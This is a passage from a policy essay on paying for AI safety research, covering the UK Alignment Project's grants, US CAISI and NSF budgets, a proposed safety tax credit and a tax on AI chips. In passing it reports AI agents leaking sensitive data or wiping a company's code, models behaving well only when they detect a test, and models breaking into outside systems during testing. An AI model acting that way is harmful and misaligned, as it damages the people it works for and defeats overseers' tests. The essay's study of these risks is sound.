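Canada contributes through CIFAR, a research organisation with government and private funding. Four Canadian projects each receive C$165,000 (about £90,000) for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000, so on these figures CIFAR's C$1 million commitment could fund a second year for only two of them.

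Other backers include Australia's AI Safety Institute, the British public funders UK Research and Innovation and ARIA, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and venture capital investors. Many of their contributions have no published value, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million comes from British taxpayers. OpenAI's share is about 21%. If the total includes Amazon's credits, OpenAI and Amazon together account for up to 39%.

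### What the grants buy

One of the Canadian projects shows why safety needs basic research. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, studies failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below

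3/*n*,

so the tester would need about 3 million clean conversations to rule out a rate of one in a million. A model that holds 100 million conversations a day would meanwhile fail about 100 times a day. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. A reliable method would help regulators as well as developers, since a safety standard is of little use if nobody can measure whether a model meets it.

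LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to act on its own goals as little as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people. The system also tracks the source and reliability of information from the web.

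Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University want to make training more predictable. Training is a search through an enormous number of possible models. Current methods find good ones, but nobody can easily predict which. With Silverstein's method, the chance of getting each kind of model follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to steer training towards models that behave well. They will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, the grant will also have helped to make models more capable.

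The funded projects have not had time to produce much. If most started around the turn of 2026 and last a year, their final reports are due from about the end of 2026. Those reports will show whether the teams delivered what they promised, but it is much harder to tell whether the work makes a catastrophe less likely. The institute does not think the problem is nearly solved. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, it warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

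### What changed under Burnham

The Burnham government has kept the institute and given it more money and more to do. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but did not say over what period. If the money covers the years to 2029/30, the institute's budget would rise to roughly £90–100 million a year.

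According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute must also publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The announcement mentions another £500 million from the Budget, but that sum also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so it does not show how much will be spent on safety research.

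Grants to outside researchers have done less well. In February 2026 the Starmer government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August the institute was telling applicants it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The extra £120 million could pay for another round, but HM Treasury did not mention grants when it described what the money was for.

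### How small the programme is

The UK's GDP is about £3 trillion a year, so the Alignment Project's £27 million is

£27 million / £3 trillion = 0.0009%,

even if all of it is spent in one year. The institute's £66 million a year is 0.0022% of GDP, and a budget of £90–100 million would be about 0.003%. Spending 1% of GDP, the level that Jones supports for the United States, would cost Britain £30 billion a year, at least 300 times as much.

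The £27 million fund would be worth its cost if it lowered everyone's risk of death in the UK by about one in five million, a change too small to measure. This assumes a value of £2 million per life, roughly the figure British officials use for road safety, which values the lives of the UK's 69 million people at about £140 trillion.

### Whether there are enough researchers

More money will not help if too few people can do the research. The Alignment Project funded fewer than 8% of its applications, so it had no shortage of applicants, but most of their proposals could have been weak.

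The shortlist is better evidence because the institute had already screened those 101 proposals and helped to improve them. It then turned down 41 of them. OpenAI said its grant would increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support, which suggests that some good proposals were still unfunded. At the average grant, funding all 41 would have cost another £18 million. If the whole shortlist was good enough, the first round therefore justifies a fund of up to about £45 million.

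It offers little evidence about how budgets hundreds of times larger would work. Even funding all 800 applicants would have cost only £360 million (about $480 million), roughly one six-hundredth of what Jones's 1% would come to in the United States. A much larger programme would also need more experts to review proposals and advise the teams, and those experts are often the people best able to do the research themselves.

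However, the supply of researchers can grow. The fund has attracted people from other fields, including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Such people already know how to do research, so they can start sooner than new students. But a one-year grant with no promise of another round gives them little reason to redirect their careers. Some may describe their existing work as alignment research, which is hard for reviewers to detect in a field this broad.

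### Whether company money compromises independence

Several of the companies that fund the Alignment Project build the models whose risks it studies. City AM said that the heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about independence. Even if a funder suppresses no findings, it can favour topics that suit its business, and researchers may avoid conclusions that would annoy a future funder.

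OpenAI says that its funding does not influence how the institute selects projects. This is plausible for the first round, because the money went to proposals that reviewers had already assessed. But the fund's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so a company that joins before a future round could have more say. Allowing companies to contribute only to the common pool would remove that risk. Refusing their money altogether would have cost the fund at least a fifth of its total, and it is reasonable for companies to help pay for research on dangers their products create.

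In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, warned instead against depending on foreign technology companies that could influence how Britain governs its data. Civo competes with some of those companies, so he has a commercial interest in the matter.

The institute's need for access to models is probably a greater threat to its independence than the grants. It could cover OpenAI's £5.6 million with less than a tenth of one year's budget, but it would have no substitute for a model that a developer refused to share. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work. Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check developers, perhaps from inside the companies, but for now he is asking the companies to cooperate.

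His government is also accepting more help from them. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but the lab may come to depend on them. A compulsory charge on developers could pay for such work, and developers couldn't withdraw the money if they disliked the results.

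## Paying for safety research in the United States: budgets and a proposed tax credit

The US government spends about an eighth as much on its AI testing body as Britain does, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies. It could pay for more safety research by funding agencies and outside researchers directly, or by giving developers a tax credit for research they do themselves. Direct funding suits work that brings developers little profit. A credit could persuade developers to do more of the work that nearly pays for itself, but the version an advocacy group proposed to Congress in 2025 might mostly reward spending that companies had already planned.

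### What the government spends now

The testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. NIST's own *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly higher CAISI budget of $11.0 million, with a request for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. Britain's institute gets £66 million a year (about $88 million), which is roughly 60 times CAISI's budget as a share of GDP.

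The larger budget would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats and for studies of Chinese models. Some of it would go towards promoting American AI abroad, so not all of it counts as safety spending. Although CAISI would grow, the same request cuts the laboratory programmes of its parent agency, NIST, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House version cuts them slightly further. In April the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to raise funding for both NIST and CAISI.

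The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in most sciences, had $8.75 billion in fiscal 2026. That included $30 million for a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data for AI. Little of the NSF's AI money goes to safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates that about 6% goes to robustness (keeping a system reliable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs) and about 2% to interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs).

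Federal civilian agencies spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Research Agenda* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, puts all federal research and development spending at nearly $150 billion a year, so civilian AI research received about 2% of the total. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body set up by Congress, called for civilian AI research spending to reach $16 billion by fiscal 2025, about five times what was actually spent that year, and $32 billion by fiscal 2026.

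The commission's target covers AI research of every kind, including work that makes models more capable, so it gives little indication of how much would go to safety. If all civilian agencies spent the same shares on robustness and interpretability as the NSF, the two fields would get about $260 million a year now and $2.6 billion at the $32 billion target. The true figures could be quite different, since agencies' priorities vary. The totals also exclude military research, such as AI Forge, a new programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes AI Forge as a start on making AI reliable.

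### What a larger programme would have to achieve

Jones's case for spending depends on the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. The research organisation RAND instead used break-even analysis in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* to examine whether a major national programme could be worth its cost under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to a summary on the debating site Society Speaks (2026).

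A break-even analysis does not start with a forecast of how well the research will work. It starts with the cost and asks how much the research would have to achieve to cover it. In a simple version, a programme costs *C* a year, AI accidents cost the country *L* a year, and AI brings benefits worth *B* a year. If the research prevents a share *r* of the losses and raises the benefits by a share *g*, it breaks even when

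*rL* + *gB* = *C*.

A safety research programme could be worth funding even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. To use invented figures, suppose the programme costs $1 billion a year and its only benefit is preventing accidents. If accidents would otherwise cost $100 billion a year, it has to prevent 1% of the losses to pay for itself. If they would cost $10 billion, it has to prevent 10%, and if they would cost less than $1 billion, it can't pay for itself. Now suppose AI also brings benefits worth $500 billion a year, and that more reliable systems would raise them by 0.1% because more people would be willing to use them. That adds $500 million a year, so the research has to prevent only half as much damage.

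Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), describes AI agents that have leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. It also cites earlier work on plausible accidents that would cost from millions to billions of dollars. None of these would be a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel much of the gain from AI. CAISI's $11 million a year would be worth spending if it prevented one $1 billion accident every 90 years.

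The method's weakness is that it shows how well the research must work without showing whether it will. A wide enough range of assumptions will include some that justify almost any budget. Jackson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. If so, research on models can prevent only part of the damage, and some of the money might do more good helping hospitals, banks and power companies recover from failures.

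### A plan for grants and fellowships

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, has published a more detailed plan for direct funding. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) identifies three subjects that need public money. The first is predicting and testing what models can do, since larger models develop abilities that researchers did not expect. The second is securing the hardware and data centres that hold a model, so that a foreign state can't steal or tamper with it. The third is how large numbers of AI agents behave together, since they might coordinate unnoticed or pass one agent's failure on to the rest.

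Kraprayoon would have the White House science office and the NSF set priorities and review progress each year. DARPA and the NSF would lead a consortium of government, companies and universities. The companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models, and in return would get government-funded help with their problems, early access to the results and the right to sell products based on them. This would give developers a commercial reason to open their models to researchers, whereas Britain's institute relies mainly on goodwill. It would also give developers more influence over what the researchers study.

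Small, fast grants would fund early ideas. Kraprayoon points to an earlier NSF scheme of this kind, in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results. For goals that are easier to define, such as a secure data centre for training large models, the government could promise in advance to buy a working product.

The plan includes a fellowship for doctoral students and recent PhD graduates to increase the number of researchers. A second group of fellows would run the fast grants for fixed terms, and those who did well could move to permanent posts at the funding agencies. The fellowship would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants, or $5–10 million for a pilot. It would help with the shortage of people who can judge proposals, which the British programme also faces.

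Agencies could start without new money by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to security and reliability. Out of the $3.3 billion total, this would take $165–330 million a year from other AI projects. By comparison, the main foundations gave roughly $550 million in 2025. Kraprayoon accepts that the full plan needs its own funding from Congress.

### Whether grants replace private money

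A grant achieves little if it pays for work that a developer would have done anyway. If an agency spends $100 million on safety research and developers respond by cutting their own spending on it by $60 million, total spending rises by only $40 million, so each extra dollar of research costs taxpayers $2.50.

CSIS argues that public research usually increases private investment, because government money supports early ideas that companies then turn into products. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise says that funding from the National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment.

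These are weak precedents for AI safety. Drug companies invest after a public discovery because they can sell the resulting drug, while much safety research produces nothing a developer can sell. Public research could also draw private money into making models more capable, which would be a success in most fields but could make AI more dangerous.

A better way to avoid displacing private research is to fund subjects that developers neglect, because they have little spending there to cut. Kraprayoon's examples include costly basic research with no early return and work to prevent failures that arise when many companies' agents interact, where it is unclear who would be liable. Even if a grant replaces some private work, the results are more likely to be published, so other developers can use them.

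### Budgets that change every year

Safety research can take several years, but Congress decides most research budgets one year at a time. NIST's total budget rose from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026, and the President then asked for $854 million for 2027. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly in 2026 despite the larger total. Congress reserved $663 million of that total for outside projects that its members had chosen.

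The NSF faces larger cuts. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association of social science groups, reports that the President asked for a cut of nearly 55%, while the House bill would cut its budget by about 20%, to $7.0 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* is more favourable and offers general support for AI research at both agencies. The two chambers have yet to agree, and the law funding the agencies in the meantime expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

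Congress has funded science more steadily than these proposals suggest. For fiscal 2026 the President wanted to cut the science agencies by 24% to 57%. Congress rejected most of the cuts, and the compromise passed by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. An annual vote also allows Congress to stop paying for programmes that fail.

A permanent legal basis would help CAISI. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, so CAISI would still depend on the yearly budget. Other bills would go further and give CAISI regulatory powers.

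### The proposed tax credit

Once a tax credit is law, a company that meets the conditions can claim it every year until it expires, without an annual vote in Congress. In early 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation began urging Republicans to include one in that year's budget reconciliation package, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Axios thought the idea had a better chance than regulation, which Republicans had almost no interest in. Congress passed the package that July without the credit.

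Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a credit of 25% for "qualifying investments" in AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer must:

- spend more on such research than in the previous year;
- publish the findings, apart from details that would create a security risk;
- maintain a frontier AI framework, which is a published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

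The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would run the scheme, with advice from NIST and others. It would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Haykel argues in *AI Security Tax Incentives* for supporting the leading developers' own research because they have the most money, expertise and access to the newest models. Outside researchers often lack that access, so a tax credit can support work that a university grant could not.

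### What a company would receive

Take a company that raises its qualifying spending from $100 million to $140 million. The memo leaves unclear whether the 25% applies to all of the spending or only to the increase. Haykel explains the formula with a fictional company that has $40 million of qualifying investments and gets 25% of the whole amount, $10 million. On that basis the growth in spending is only a condition for claiming, and the company here would receive

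25% × $140 million = $35 million.

If the credit covered only the increase, it would receive 25% × $40 million = $10 million.

A further ambiguity is that Haykel calls the result the "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. A credit reduces the tax bill itself, while an exemption reduces only the income on which the company pays tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, exempting $10 million saves a company $2.1 million. The possible outcomes therefore differ widely:

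| How the formula works | Tax saved | Saving per extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on all $140 million | $35 million | 88 cents |
| Credit on the $40 million increase | $10 million | 25 cents |
| Exemption based on all $140 million | $7.35 million | 18 cents |
| Exemption based on the increase | $2.1 million | 5 cents |

The first version is the most generous but also the most wasteful. Under it, a company that raised its spending from $100 million to $101 million would save $25.25 million in tax, while a credit on the increase alone would save it $250,000. The first version would also cost far more than the government now spends on testing, since the $35 million for a single company is three times CAISI's budget.

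With a baseline that moves every year, the company gets no credit under either version for staying at $140 million after it reaches that level. It could cut its spending to $100 million for a year, return to $140 million and claim the credit again. Comparing each year's spending with the average of several earlier years would reduce the gain from doing this.

A growing company could also meet the condition without giving safety any more priority. If its total research budget rose from $1 billion to $2 billion and its spending on safety research rose from $100 million to $140 million, the company would still qualify, even though safety's share of the budget would fall from 10% to 7%. Congress could prevent this by requiring the share to rise as well as the amount.

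### How far 25% would change decisions

In the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe, $1 billion of safety work was worth only $0.5 billion to the company. If the whole sum qualified, a 25% credit would cut the company's cost to $0.75 billion, and it would still lose money. The credit changes the decision only for projects that return between 75 cents and a dollar to the company for each dollar spent. Those projects are worth having, but they are the closest to ordinary product development. Research with a large public benefit and little private return would need a much higher credit or a grant.

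Americans for Responsible Innovation supports its case with the history of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on severe risks from AI. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power in 2023 and disbanded it less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This shows that commercial pressure can displace safety work, but it is less clear that a credit would have helped. When computing power is scarce, giving some to the safety team means taking it from a product, and a 25% discount will not change that choice if the product earns enough.

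### Relabelling ordinary work as safety

The credit would reward companies for describing existing work as safety research. The eight subjects that qualify include AI alignment and security, but also data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration". A study of how office workers correct a chatbot's mistakes could plausibly count as human-AI collaboration, even if the company ran it to sell more subscriptions. If the company in the example moved $40 million of such studies into its safety budget, it would save up to $35 million in tax without doing any new research.

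The proposal offers some protection against relabelling, because publication lets outsiders see what the money paid for and the IRS could ask NIST to help define what qualifies. Crediting only increases in spending would limit what companies gain, because relabelled work would raise the next year's baseline and so earn the credit only once. But a published paper doesn't show whether the company would have done the work anyway. The exception for sensitive findings also makes it hardest to check research on cyberattacks or biological weapons, where openness could be dangerous.

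Restricting the credit to a shorter list of subjects, such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control, would help more, though Congress would then exclude some useful work and companies would still argue over what qualifies. Applicants for grants can also present ordinary projects as safety research, but reviewers can question a proposal before any money is paid, while tax officials usually see the claim afterwards and are not experts in AI.

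### Companies and researchers that pay no tax

An ordinary tax credit is worth nothing in a year when a company owes no tax. A developer that spends heavily on computing power may make a loss even as its sales grow quickly. If the law let it save the credit for a profitable year, the credit would still be worth less than immediate cash, especially to a start-up that might not survive that long.

Haykel suggests that a loss-making developer could receive a refundable or transferable credit. With a refundable credit, the government pays the company any part of the credit that exceeds its tax bill, so the company in the example could get $10 million or $35 million in cash. With a transferable credit, the company sells the credit to another company that owes tax, probably for slightly less than face value. Both would solve the problem for developers, but a refundable credit is in effect a grant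 that nobody reviewed in advance, which makes the definition of qualifying research more important.

Neither would help universities or independent laboratories, because the proposal covers only developers of frontier models. A government that wanted outsiders to test those developers' claims would still have to pay for that work directly.

### Penalties and credits for buyers

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel of the University of Alabama propose a broader use of the tax system in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*. They argue that spending on safety is tiny or mainly for show. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, they would redesign existing research tax credits to reward basic and applied safety work. They would also give credits to customers who buy safe AI, impose rising tax penalties on companies that fail to comply, and spend the proceeds on public research into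 AI safety.

The additions address some weaknesses of a credit for developers alone. A discount for buyers could make safe products sell better, which might motivate developers more than a small saving on research. Penalties could affect even unprofitable companies, provided the law did not base them on profit. They would also shift some of the cost from taxpayers to careless developers. However, revenue from penalties would shrink as more companies complied, so public research could not rely on it for long.

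Someone would also have to decide which products are safe and which companies have complied. Tests can miss rare failures, and they can miss models that behave well only when they detect a test. If the government gave a discount on every model that passed, some buyers would get public money for choosing an unsafe one. Better tests would make the scheme more workable, and CAISI and the NSF could already fund research on them through grants.

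## A tax on AI chips to pay for safety research

Jones ends his paper by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax of 1% or less would pay for a much larger research budget than today's, but no realistic rate would raise the 1% of GDP that Jones has in mind. Making chips more expensive could also make AI either safer or more dangerous.

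A tax on AI chips raises the price of compute, which may change what developers do, and brings in money that could pay for safety research. A government could pursue either aim alone, by paying for research out of income tax or by spending the proceeds of a chip tax on roads. The aims also conflict, because a chip that nobody buys yields no revenue. A government that mainly wants money for research should set a low rate on as many chips as possible. One that wants to slow AI down needs a high rate and shouldn't rely on the revenue.

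### How the government would collect it

A chip tax would be an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular good, such as petrol or cigarettes. The law would have to specify who owes it. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) names data-centre operators, chip importers and chip exporters as the possible payers. Collecting the tax at the border would be simplest, because customs officers already record the value of imports. A tax on sales would miss companies that design AI chips for their own use, as Google does, unless the law also covered chips that are never sold.

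The United States already taxes some advanced chips, so it has a system for collecting a chip tax. A 25% import duty took effect in January 2026, but an exemption for large data centres covers most of the machines that the AI industry imports (Hsiao 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said that a broader tariff is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

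The company that pays the tax to the government may not bear its cost. If Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, raised its prices by the full amount of the tax, data centres would pay more and might pass the cost on to their customers. But when factories cannot make enough chips, a seller may already be charging as much as buyers will pay. The tax then comes out of the seller's profit, and the price of compute hardly changes. A tax during a shortage could raise money without discouraging anyone from buying compute. If Nvidia has been holding its prices down to keep its customers loyal, it could pass on more of the tax.

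### What it would raise

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in a single quarter, and about 93% of it came from data centres, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). A 1% tax on those data-centre sales would raise

1% × 93% × $115.8 billion = $1.1 billion

a quarter, or $4.3 billion a year, if sales did not change. One per cent of US GDP is now about $320 billion. At an annual rate Nvidia's data-centre sales are about $431 billion, so the tax would have to be 74%.

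A US tax would not reach all of these sales, because Nvidia's chips can go from factories in Asia to foreign data centres without entering the United States. Imports give a better idea of what the US government could tax. Hsiao counts $143.2 billion of imported computer processing units in the first half of 2026, or about $286 billion a year. That figure probably includes some machines that have little to do with AI.

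| Money for research each year | Tax on Nvidia's data-centre sales worldwide | Tax on US imports of processing units |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.23% | 0.35% |
| $56 billion (Jones's simple rule with corrected units) | 13% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 23% | 35% |
| $320 billion (1% of GDP) | 74% | 112% |

The lower rows are too optimistic because they assume that buyers order as many chips as before. If buyers instead spent a fixed total of $431 billion, including tax, and sellers passed on the whole tax, the government would have to take 74% of that total to raise $320 billion. This would mean a tax of about 290% on the seller's price, and purchases would fall by about three-quarters. A 1% tax would still raise almost $4.3 billion, so uncertainty about how buyers would respond matters little at low rates.

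The revenue would also be unsteady. Nvidia's sales doubled in a year, and a slump could halve them as quickly. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes an excise tax on AI, describes excise taxes as a relatively small and volatile part of government revenue. Research teams need funding that lasts several years, so the government would have to save some revenue from good years.

*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would add 15.6% to the cost of building a data centre. It also estimates that the tariff would put $900 billion of investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk, costing the country about $180 billion a year. That annual figure is the $900 billion spread over five years, so the estimate appears to count every dollar of cancelled construction as a loss,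 although investors could put much of the money to other uses. If construction costs rise in proportion to the tax rate, a 1% tax would add about 0.6%.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a higher price for compute can either increase or reduce safety. Developers split their compute between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. They choose at the same time, and each does the best it can given what the others do.

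If a developer spends an amount *z* of compute on performance and *x* on safety, its performance *p* and its odds *s* of avoiding a disaster are

*p* = *Bz*^*β*

*s* = *Ax*^*α* / *p*^*θ*.

*B* measures how productive its work on performance is, and *A* measures the same for safety. *β* and *α* set how quickly performance and safety improve with more compute. The crucial number, *θ*, measures how much harder safety becomes as the system becomes more capable. When *θ* is high, the same safety work achieves much less on a powerful model than on a weak one.

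A tax that makes compute dearer leads developers to buy less of it. If a developer cuts both uses by the same proportion, it does less safety work, but it also has a less capable system to make safe. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the smaller system is safer only if *θβ* is greater than *α*, or

*θ* > *α*/*β*.

Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute (*α* and *β* are 0.5), and a developer starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If it halves the compute it uses for safety and for performance, that chance falls to about 7% when *θ* is 2. When *θ* is 0.5, the chance rises to about 12%, because doing less safety work raises the risk more than having a weaker model lowers it.

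In the full model, developers can also change how they split their compute. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition still determines the result when the developers are identical. They have not proved this, but they solved the model by computer for many combinations of inputs and found that the pattern held.

Nobody knows whether cheaper compute would make real AI systems safer or more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, which they treat as a case where cheaper compute could improve safety. This is weak evidence against a tax, because teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is a different problem from controlling an agent that can work for hours without help, and the second may get harder much faster as models improve.

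The model also gives a reason to be cautious about exemptions, which leave some developers with cheaper compute than others. If one developer gets a large enough advantage, its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety, but a modest advantage can increase the risk. Even favouring the more careful developer can do so, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. A chip tax that exempted companies with American factories, or laboratories with a good safety record, could therefore make AI development more dangerous.

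Spending the tax revenue on published safety research makes every developer's safety work more productive, which means a higher *A* in the model. Doubling *A* would cut a 10% chance of disaster to about 5% if developers changed nothing else. They might respond by moving some compute from safety to performance, and Jensen and colleagues do not test how large that shift would be. The research spending helps whether *θ* is high or low, at least before developers adjust, while the higher chip price helps only when *θ* is high.

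### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A tax on chips charges for an input to AI systems rather than for the harm they cause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that even charging for the harm directly fails when developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk.

In their model, a developer can release a new system to everyone, test it first on a limited number of users, or withdraw it. One possible tax makes the developer pay for any damage after it happens. This gives the right incentive if the developer and the regulator agree on the risk, but it can fail if they disagree. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion and could cause $20 billion of damage. A regulator who puts the chance of damage at 10% expects a loss of $2 billion and would keep the system off the market. A developer who puts it at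 1% expects to pay only $0.2 billion and would release it.

The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the damage. That would stop the release in this example, but it would not lead the developer to run the right tests. An optimistic developer expects tests to go well, so it overvalues the chance to learn from them and tries the system on too many people. Correcting this requires a higher tax on optimistic developers than on pessimistic ones. But the regulator cannot see what a developer believes, and every developer would gain by pretending to be pessimistic.

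Guerreiro and colleagues would replace the tax with a two-stage decision. The regulator either allows the release or orders a limited test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. The rule works whatever the developer believes. It gives the best outcome by the regulator's estimate of the risk, so a regulator with poor judgement would still make poor decisions. It also assumes that a limited test is fairly safe, but the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests.

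Not all developers fit the assumption that they are optimists. Amodei, for example, puts the risk of catastrophe far higher than superforecasters do. But a developer can be pessimistic about AI in general and still be too confident about their own company's next model, and it is their view of that model that affects its release.

Limited liability is another obstacle, as Guerreiro and Rebelo emphasise in an earlier version of the work, because a company cannot pay more tax than it has assets. Collecting the money first is one way round this, since a bankrupt developer could not avoid a payment it had already made. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, suggest that a developer could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The deposit would still do little to restrain a developer that expects to get it back, and no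 company could afford one large enough to cover a catastrophe.

### Whether chips are the right thing to tax

Faivre and Cen argue that what to tax should depend on the tax's purpose. A tax meant to discourage harm should apply to something that rises and falls with the harm, that officials can measure and that the taxpayer can reduce. A tax meant to pay for oversight need only apply to the kind of activity that makes oversight necessary. Chips are easy to count, but taxing them is much better suited to paying for oversight than to discouraging harm.

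Compute is a poor measure of danger because the same chip can help train a frontier model, search for new drugs or answer a shop's customers. Two developers with the same number of chips would also pay the same tax even though they can create very different risks, for example if one is building the world's most capable model and the other is copying what its rivals did a year ago.

A high tax could also push developers to find methods that need fewer chips, which would make the number of chips a less reliable guide to danger over time. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. They welcome this because it saves energy and lets smaller companies compete. For safety, the result is mixed because efficient methods also reduce the number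 of chips needed to build a dangerous model. Laws that define frontier models by training compute have a similar weakness.

To address the risks of very large models, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits instead of chips, although they note that such a tax would not distinguish good uses from bad ones. It would also currently miss some of the main developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Ramzanali points out, are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A chip tax would still affect these companies if their suppliers passed on the cost.

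Harmless users would also pay the tax, and how much this matters depends on the rate. Bornstein and Bedi put the price of an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, at $30,000. A university laboratory that bought eight would pay $2,400 in tax at a 1% rate. OpenAI, which by their estimate would need at least 120,000 to answer its users' questions, would pay at least $36 million. At 74%, the laboratory would pay nearly $180,000, enough to stop some useful research. Congress could exempt universities and hospitals, but it would then have to stop companies from buying chips through them, which is probably not worth the trouble at 1%.

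### Moving data centres abroad

A tax on chips in the United States gives companies a reason to build data centres elsewhere, because a data centre can serve customers in other countries. Bornstein and Bedi raise this objection to an earlier proposal to charge data centres $0.052 for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Other countries want the business, and in November 2026 the US government agreed to let tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips go to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

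If companies moved abroad, the United States would lose revenue and investment, and its officials might find it harder to inspect the models that worried them. A dangerous model could still harm Americans from another country.

The threat of companies moving abroad is serious with a 25% tax but weak with a 1% tax. A company that moved to save 0.6% of its construction costs would have to find land, power and skilled workers abroad, and any delay could easily cost it more than the tax.

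The US government also has some control over where chips go. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a rule announced in November restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for sales to five more countries. The rule leaves fewer places to move to, but many friendly countries remain open.

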